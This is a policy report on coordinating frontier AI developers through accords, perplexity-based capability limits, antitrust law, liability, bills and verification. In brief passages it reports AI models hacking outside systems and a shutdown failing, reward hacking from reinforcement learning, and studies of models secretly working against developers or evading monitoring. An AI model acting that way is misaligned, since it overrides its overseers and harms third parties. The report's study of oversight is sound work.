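On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX's AI division) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include all five American developers that Epoch AI listed as leaders in computing power, but no Chinese developer.

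Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that each company is supposed to set up:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
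| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. It contains no penalties, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

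Gan argues that the accord does not slow the race because it lets each developer choose its own speed. Each gains as much as before from speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because they set no limit on speed.

The accord could still reduce risk by improving safety work. If audits made safety research more productive, developers in the model would cancel only 26 to 34 percent of the gain by going faster. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

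That omission matters because several failures in 2026 were failures of control. In OpenAI's September accident, the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown did not. A team assigned to test the shutdown might have found the fault before the accident. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Such warnings would be harder to ignore if a board committee heard them directly from the checking team.

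The accord may also make a stronger agreement easier to reach. Companies could use their regular meetings to negotiate a limit on speed, and outside evaluators could later check whether they comply with it. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the companies do not have to publish their audit results. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned in September, in remarks reported by the Los Angeles Times, that independent auditing would remain "company-controlled" until companies settled their measures and made them public.

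Whether the accord leads to further steps depends partly on what its signatories and the government intend, and their intentions already differed on the day. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu. The accord sets no limit on speed, and it could delay one if officials regard the problem as solved.

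### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a limit on capability in November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring models by how well they predict text. A language model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece, called a token. If it gives the actual tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its log-perplexity is

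−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

A lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 37 percent. A score of 0.69 would mean a probability of 50 percent.

OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

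Perplexity tracks the general ability that a model gains in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki thinks new and unforeseen abilities come mainly from this stage. He also warns that AI could soon produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining, perhaps as early as 2027. Those discoveries would let a developer build a stronger model without exceeding a limit on computing power, whereas a limit on perplexity would apply however the developer achieved the improvement.

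In an OpenAI essay on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first one, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

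Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on December 4 by publishing figures for Anthropic's own models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its pretraining score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

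| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 on the pretraining score would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have almost equal pretraining scores, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140.

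Kaplan also warned that a measure becomes easier to game once developers have to meet it. A developer normally wants the best possible score, but under a limit it would want a worse one, which it could get by doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this shift could itself be dangerous, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend.

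These are strong objections to a limit on perplexity alone. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI proposes to combine it with other tests. Kaplan's alternatives include capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded evaluators, and a delay before developers use a frontier model to build its successor. A combined standard could therefore satisfy both companies in principle. It would be harder to enforce than a single number because developers could disagree about what to do when a model passed one measure and failed another.

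thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers also use different test data and divide text into tokens in different ways. Their published scores are therefore not comparable. An agreement would need a common test, probably on text that no developer had used in training.

The larger gap is that OpenAI did not say where the agreement's first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki set no date. OpenAI gave up something by publishing its scores, because they help competitors judge its progress. That makes the offer more credible than a statement of support, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop at a particular score.

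### When cooperation becomes collusion

An agreement that binds developers may also break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could fall into this group because it is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

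The danger depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume after they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions:

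| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Developers sign a formal agreement to pause together | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
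| A statute requires every developer to pause | Largely absent, because the companies are obeying the law |

The features that keep developers to a pause, such as commitments, notification, inspections and penalties, are also good evidence that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be legally safer, but rivals would have little reason to trust it.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defense. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding endangered the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Court rejected this as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to this defense from frontier AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company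 that relied on it would risk years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

The threat of antitrust action may discourage more modest cooperation too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources among the activities it may deter. The accord's regular meetings to set standards may also raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm's analysis that Gan cites.

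Amodei and Altman seem to disagree mostly because they were discussing different measures. Amodei was discussing limits on the rate of progress when he wrote that some forms of coordination "will require government support". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company can admit evaluators, publish its perplexity scores or delay its own training run without agreeing to anything with a competitor. By contrast, if developers adopted the common limit that OpenAI later proposed by promising one another not to build models beyond a certain score, Felstead's reasoning would put that promise among the riskiest arrangements.

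The government could reduce this uncertainty without a new law. An earlier article by Felstead in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. The proposed guidance would help with joint testing and research, but it would do less for a binding pause because private plaintiffs and state officials could still sue.

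### Whether a pact would protect the leaders

Antitrust law exists because companies can use a worthy purpose as cover for limiting competition. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised this objection to Amodei's plan. According to the Los Angeles Times, he warned that a few powerful companies in one country would set the standards and the pace for everyone, and he opposed letting them do so "behind an antitrust waiver". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argues that people should be wary when someone with as large a stake in AI as Amodei calls for aggressive regulation.

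A safety rule can hurt small companies even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI committed to computing power for 2026, but 20 percent of a newcomer's budget of $100 million. Limits on the speed of development also tend to keep the leading companies ahead, since everyone slows down by the same amount. And companies that meet to discuss safety could also exchange plans about prices or products.

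One reply is that the rules can apply only to developers at the frontier. According to Mynavi News, the legislation Amodei proposes would cover companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability. A newcomer would avoid the main costs until it had nearly caught up. A limit on capability would also help it catch up, because the leaders would have to wait at the limit. The rules would still restrict a company trying to overtake the leaders, but exempting it would defeat the agreement's purpose if its model were as dangerous as theirs.

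Felstead agrees that people are right to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, and he opposes a general exemption for AI companies. He favors a narrow exemption for safety agreements, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. Gan also distinguishes limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Barring the companies from discussing prices and products would address part of Gomez's objection, but he would still object if the leading companies wrote the rules among themselves.

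## Laws, liability and payments that change the incentives

A statute can bind developers that would never sign a private agreement, and it avoids the antitrust risk of such an agreement. Besides ordering developers to slow down, a government can make unsafe work more expensive, reduce what the winner gains, or make safety cheaper.

### Liability for accidents

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. Suppose an accident would do $400 billion of damage to outsiders, and a safety measure that costs the developer $3 billion would cut the chance of it from 2 percent to 1 percent. The measure would save the public an expected $4 billion. A developer that owes nothing for accidents has no reason to buy it, but one that must pay for all the damage would spend the $3 billion to save itself an expected $4 billion.

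But a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer's assets and insurance come to $100 billion, an accident can cost it no more than that, and the measure saves it only $1 billion. The measure would be worth buying only if the developer had more than $300 billion to lose. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, the measure would save the developer at most $2 billion, so it wouldn't be worth buying however wealthy the developer was. And if a disaster destroyed the company or the courts, nobody could collect anything, so liability would give the developer no reason to prevent the disaster beyond its own fear of it.

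These figures assume that the developer pays for every accident, however careful it was. Amodei prefers fault-based liability, in which companies pay for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care" (quoted by thezvi). If a court would treat the measure as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing, while one that skips it has a 2 percent chance of losing everything. Spending $3 billion on the measure is then worthwhile for any developer with more than $150 billion, half the previous threshold. However, a court has to decide what reasonable care was, which is difficult when developers don't know how to make a model safe.

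A law could also charge companies extra for small accidents that warn of larger ones. Suppose the developer with $100 billion also has a 20 percent chance of a $1 billion accident, and the same safety measure halves that chance too. A surcharge of $30 billion on each small accident would raise the developer's total expected saving from the measure to $4.1 billion, enough to justify the measure's cost. After a small accident, the company could pay the surcharge and a court would still exist to collect it. The surcharge wouldn't help with a disaster that comes without warning.

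Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with safety legislation, but thinks liability isn't enough by itself. thezvi agrees on both points. A statute can require only the precautions that lawmakers thought of, while liability also gives a developer a reason to take precautions that it alone knows about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, describes liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give the other obligations consequences. It adds that the framework states this only as a principle, which somebody still has to turn into a workable standard.

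### Fines and rewards in a repeated race

Developers can be penalised for unsafe behaviour before anything goes wrong. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* adds penalties to the repeated race of Han and colleagues, in which safe developers move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at a higher speed s. A safe developer that sees its rival act unsafely slows the rival down in the next round, for instance by reporting it or refusing to share research, and gives up some of its own speed to do so.

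With a large prize and s = 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from a setback probability, p, of 0.33 to 0.78. Let the penalty cost each side the same amount of speed, z. If z is 1.5 or more, neither developer ever finishes when a punisher meets an unsafe rival. Recklessness then wins nothing against punishers, and they take over wherever p exceeds 0.33, which covers the whole dilemma zone. A milder penalty only makes the unsafe developer win later. In a long race with a large prize, the paper's assumptions imply that punishers take over when

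p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2z),

so a penalty of 0.5 lowers the threshold only from 0.78 to 0.71.

A government can penalize an unsafe developer without slowing its safe rival. If the penalty brings the unsafe developer's speed below 1, the safe one wins the prize, and safety spreads at every value of p, even zero. When p is below 0.33, however, the penalty would enforce safety in the innovation zone, which the paper calls over-regulation.

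In the paper's model, safe developers can also reward each other with extra speed, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. According to the abstract, rewards can speed up development while keeping it safe, without the problem of over-regulation. Suppose a reward adds 0.8 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.1 from the giver's. Two developers that reward each other move at 1.7, faster than two unsafe ones at 1.5, and run no risk of a setback. But an unsafe developer can still beat a safe one to the prize. In this example, safety spreads only when p is above 0.62, although it would be better for the pair at any p. Rewards for safe conduct may therefore need to be combined with penalties.

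### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to share the gains widely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to the 2013 Oxford model and finds that it can also make the race safer, because a developer that loses still benefits from the winner's donations.

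Let τ be the share of the prize that each developer pledges, and d how bad a donation is in the developers' eyes. At d = 0 they value a donation as much as winning the money themselves, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity, e, by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If e = 1, each developer pledges half, and d = 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56. When all capabilities are public, a leader ahead by 0.3 then chooses a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3. For two developers with µ = 2, the average risk of disaster falls from 42 to 25 percent, and each one's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49, because the lower risk outweighs the part of the prize they give up.

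All of this depends on developers caring about where the money goes. At d = 1, the clause doesn't change enmity. It halves the prize, but a disaster still destroys everything the winner would have kept, so the balance between speed and safety stays the same. An ordinary tax on the winner's profits has the same defect in this model if developers don't value what the government does with the revenue.

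A developer may refuse to join if it is far enough ahead. With half the prize pledged and d = 0.2, winning safely is worth 0.9 instead of 1. A leader ahead by 0.3 has an expected payoff of 0.3 without the clause and 0.49 with it, so it joins. Only a leader ahead by more than 0.9 does better without the clause. The paper finds that developers rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, and that they gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

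Others might stay out because they would benefit from a safer race whether they joined or not. The paper's solution is a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. A harder problem is that a company with such enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. In the model, the winner can also divide the prize. According to the paper, the prize could include market share or economic power, but it is hard to see how a company would give away half of its dominance, and a government seeking a military advantage would not want to share it.

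### Cheaper safety and faster development

Safety research and capability research both use computing power, so a tax on chips makes both more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, finds that if developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only when performance grows faster with spending than safety does. In a hypothetical example, the odds of disaster equal danger divided by protection, and a tax halves the computing power each developer can buy. The odds fall by 29 percent if danger falls by 50 percent and protection by 30 percent, but they rise by 40 percent if danger falls by 30 percent and protection by 50 percent.

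The same study found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer could bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired. A smaller subsidy usually reduces the danger if it goes to a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often increases it if the developer is only somewhat more worried. A likely reason is that modest help lets a careful developer that was behind catch up with its rivals.

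Even a subsidy for safety research alone may not reduce risk, because developers may go faster when they are better protected. Trager and several colleagues built their model of safety and performance around this possibility. In a stripped-down race, two developers each choose a speed v, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability v/a, where a is the state of safety knowledge. The loser gets nothing, and so does the winner if there is a disaster. The equilibrium speed is a/3, so the risk of disaster is one third whatever a is. If researchers double a, both developers double their speed, and the risk does not change.

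The result changes if speed itself is expensive. When each unit of speed costs a developer one twelfth of the prize, the risk becomes

1/(3 + a/3).

Doubling safety knowledge (a) from 3 to 6 now lowers the risk from 25 to 20 percent, because speed rises by only 60 percent, from 0.75 to 1.2. If a law had held speed at 0.75, the risk would have halved to 12.5 percent. Spending on safety research therefore reduces risk much more when chip prices or a legal limit keep developers from going faster in response.

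A proposed California bill, State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, would require safety research rather than make it less expensive. Major developers would have to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Gan's model suggests that developers would offset much of the gain by speeding up development if the law didn't limit their speed. Developers would also have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research, so the verifiers would need a workable definition of each.

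### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. He argues that voluntary commitments are not enough because a single company that backs out of them can put the public in danger, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Mynavi News summarizes the principles as follows:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
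- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed third party tests the models. Officials can stop training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Developers have to admit them and let them check that safety measures work as described.
- **A waiting period.** A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
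- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** Officials can block the training or use of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

The first three would make unsafe work easier to discover. thezvi doubts that assessments and tests would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, and kept a separate one that it treats as its real policy.

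The waiting period limits speed directly. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compared it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. A 75-day wait adds about 10 percent to a two-year development cycle and more than 60 percent to a four-month cycle, and it makes a one-month cycle three and a half times as long. However fast AI became at improving itself, a developer could go through no more than about four to six generations a year.

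The rule would have gaps. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the wait would apply to frontier models with significantly higher capabilities, so a developer might try to advance through a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. It could also keep using its previous model for research while it waited. The fifth principle would cover some of these cases because it depends on the level a model has reached. It would also give developers a reason to compete on safety, since the first to meet the next standard could move on first.

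Some critics want a much stricter law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts said the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, which would remove the incentive to race to build it if governments could enforce the ban everywhere. Amodei opposes even a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

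### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the main source for the table.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Incentive it changes | Status on December 4 |
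|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside organizations verify developers' practices, with no binding federal safety standards | Unsafe work becomes easier to discover | Representative Lori Trahan is revising a bill from July |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | An unapproved model earns nothing from customers | Senator Adam Schiff has introduced it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet federal standards | Unsafe work costs more, and officials can limit speed | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican |

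The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development when faced with an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such an emergency power barely changes the ordinary incentive to hurry. The original also barred states from adding certain duties of their own. On November 19 Trahan, who co-wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, published a summary of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

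Schiff's argument for oversight is much like the one behind the models of AI races. He said the industry faced "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. His licensing system would remove the reward for rushing an unsafe model to market. But as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the approval applies to release, so a developer might still gain by using an unapproved model internally to build a stronger one.

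The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common rule on speed. It would cover internal use as well as release, and would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to limit how fast capabilities grow. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, including a hack that nobody ordered. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

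Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. The entire full-speed race in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months. Developers that expected limits might also hurry to get as far as possible before the limits began.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*,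 2026).

In September, Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A company that would lose by slowing down alone can still gain from a law that binds its rivals too, though it might also support such a law in the hope of writing the rules.

### Captured regulators

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses aligning the officials who could shut it down, and that companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. A September paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also warns of regulatory capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen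 Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Auditors who depend on developers for fees have a reason not to upset them.

Anthropic's own lobbying gives the worry some support. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Amodei's principles six weeks later went further and included a power to block models.

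Having more than one enforcer is one protection against this. If states can pass stricter laws and victims can still sue, they can hold a company to account even if it captures the federal agency. Using government testers instead of private auditors would also remove the testers' financial dependence on developers. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the government could test the roughly five frontier developers faster and more independently than a new private industry could. It warns, however, that requiring tests before release works only as well as the agency can keep up with new models.

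### Rules in one country and lost benefits

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* raises the objection that if only the United States paused, Chinese models would catch up and the danger might come from them instead. Amodei's reply is to protect the American lead by other means. InfoCom lists these as blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending Chinese use of foreign data centers over the internet, and better protecting model weights and trade secrets.

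The more often a waiting period applied, the more of the lead it would use up. With two new generations a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to four to six months each year. If the leaders lost that much progress and their Chinese rivals lost none, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last between one and three years. This estimate is pessimistic because developers can keep working with older models during a wait and because followers learn less when the leaders slow down. It still suggests that a national waiting period can provide time for other measures but can't replace them.

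Regulation may also delay useful products. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from higher tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, most of which are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

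A short delay can benefit society as a whole. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, putting off AI's benefits by 75 days reduces their value by about 0.6 percent, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing them all by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A patient who dies while waiting for a cure loses far more than 0.6 percent. But the waiting period Amodei proposes would restrict only the use of a finished model in building its successor, so doctors and other customers could still use the model.

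## Verifying that rivals keep to an agreement

If AI developers agreed to a waiting period, they couldn't easily see whether their rivals were observing it, because the restricted work takes place on each developer's own computers. Most agreements to slow down would have the same weakness. A developer that keeps to an agreement needs to be able to find out, in time to respond, whether the others are breaking it.

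### How quickly cheating must come to light

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma again and again. In each period, each gets R if both are careful and P if both race, and a lone racer gets T. Both start out careful. If one of them cheats, the other notices after L periods, and from then on both race. A payoff one period away is worth d times as much as the same payoff today. The cheat gains T − R in each period before discovery and loses R − P in each period after it, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

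(T − R)(1 − dᴸ) ≤ (R − P)dᴸ.

With the payoffs from the start of the report (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the agreement holds only if dᴸ is at least one half. At d = 0.9, dᴸ is 0.53 for a lag of six periods and 0.48 for a lag of seven, so the lag can be at most six periods. If racing alone is worth 7 instead of 5, dᴸ has to be at least two thirds, and the lag can be at most three periods.

The inequality assumes that the cheat's head start is worthless once the other developer responds. If the lead still gave the cheat a payoff of 2 in each later period instead of 1, the longest lag in the first example would fall from six periods to three. If it gave the cheat 3 or more, cheating would be worthwhile after any delay. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore want inspectors to detect a breach before the violator has gained any meaningful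 advantage.

Real inspectors might catch a cheat in any period, rather than after a fixed delay. If their chance of doing so is the same in every period, 11 percent is enough to deter cheating when T is 5, and 22 percent when T is 7. Several weak methods can together reach the lower figure, since three independent methods with a 4 percent chance each give a combined chance of 11.5 percent. False alarms raise the chance needed. If an honest developer faces a 5 percent risk per period that a false alarm will end the agreement, it gains less from honesty, and when T is 5 the inspectors need a 21 percent chance of catching a cheat instead of 11 percent.

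### What leaves a trace

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to check that the work a developer declares is what it claims to be. They also have to make sure that it does no undeclared work, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. The difficulty depends on the activity:

| Activity | Physical trace | What inspectors would need to see |
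|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Thousands of chips, with their power supply and cooling | Records of what the chips were training |
| Internal use of a model | Chips and power, but the same as for serving customers | Logs of which model ran and for what purpose |
| AI-run research | Very little for small experiments | Code, experiment records and staff |
| Safety tests | Almost none | The models, the results and the people who ran the tests |

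Research is probably the hardest of these to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer would need to test a new method on more chips before relying on it, which would make the research easier to detect.

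Outsiders also know little about how companies use their own models. Fist, Khan and colleagues found in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies disclose most information about automating their research voluntarily and in limited form, if at all. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those that occur during internal use. Companies can also choose to give outsiders more access, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

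### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who works on site can learn much that satellites and power meters miss. Companies could report on themselves, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit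 SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's program, announced on November 16, is narrower. A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's alignment tests. Goodfire analyzes models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

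None of the four can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

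None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but an agreement between rivals would depend most on that kind of check. Verifying a pact on speed would require permanent evaluators who can report when a training run began and what the company is doing with its newest model. METR's position at Anthropic comes closer to this than any arrangement at OpenAI.

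Rivals would still have to trust conclusions without seeing all the evidence, because Anthropic considers some details of its computing power and training too sensitive to publish. An evaluator could withhold those details and tell rivals only whether the company had stayed within the limit. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries some of the experts cited in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The members of an agreement could require each company to get the others' consent to its choice of evaluator.

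Chinese developers have no comparable arrangement. China's regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but the rules don't give independent evaluators ongoing access during development, according to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express.

### Counting chips and finding data centers

Embedded evaluators can check only the sites they know about. To rule out unknown sites, governments would have to track every advanced chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. The small number of suppliers makes this more practical. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

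A registry works best for new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million but had located the data centers of only 15 percent, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

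Satellite images can help inspectors find large data centers. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to find, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state deliberately hiding a site could keep even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s from being detected.

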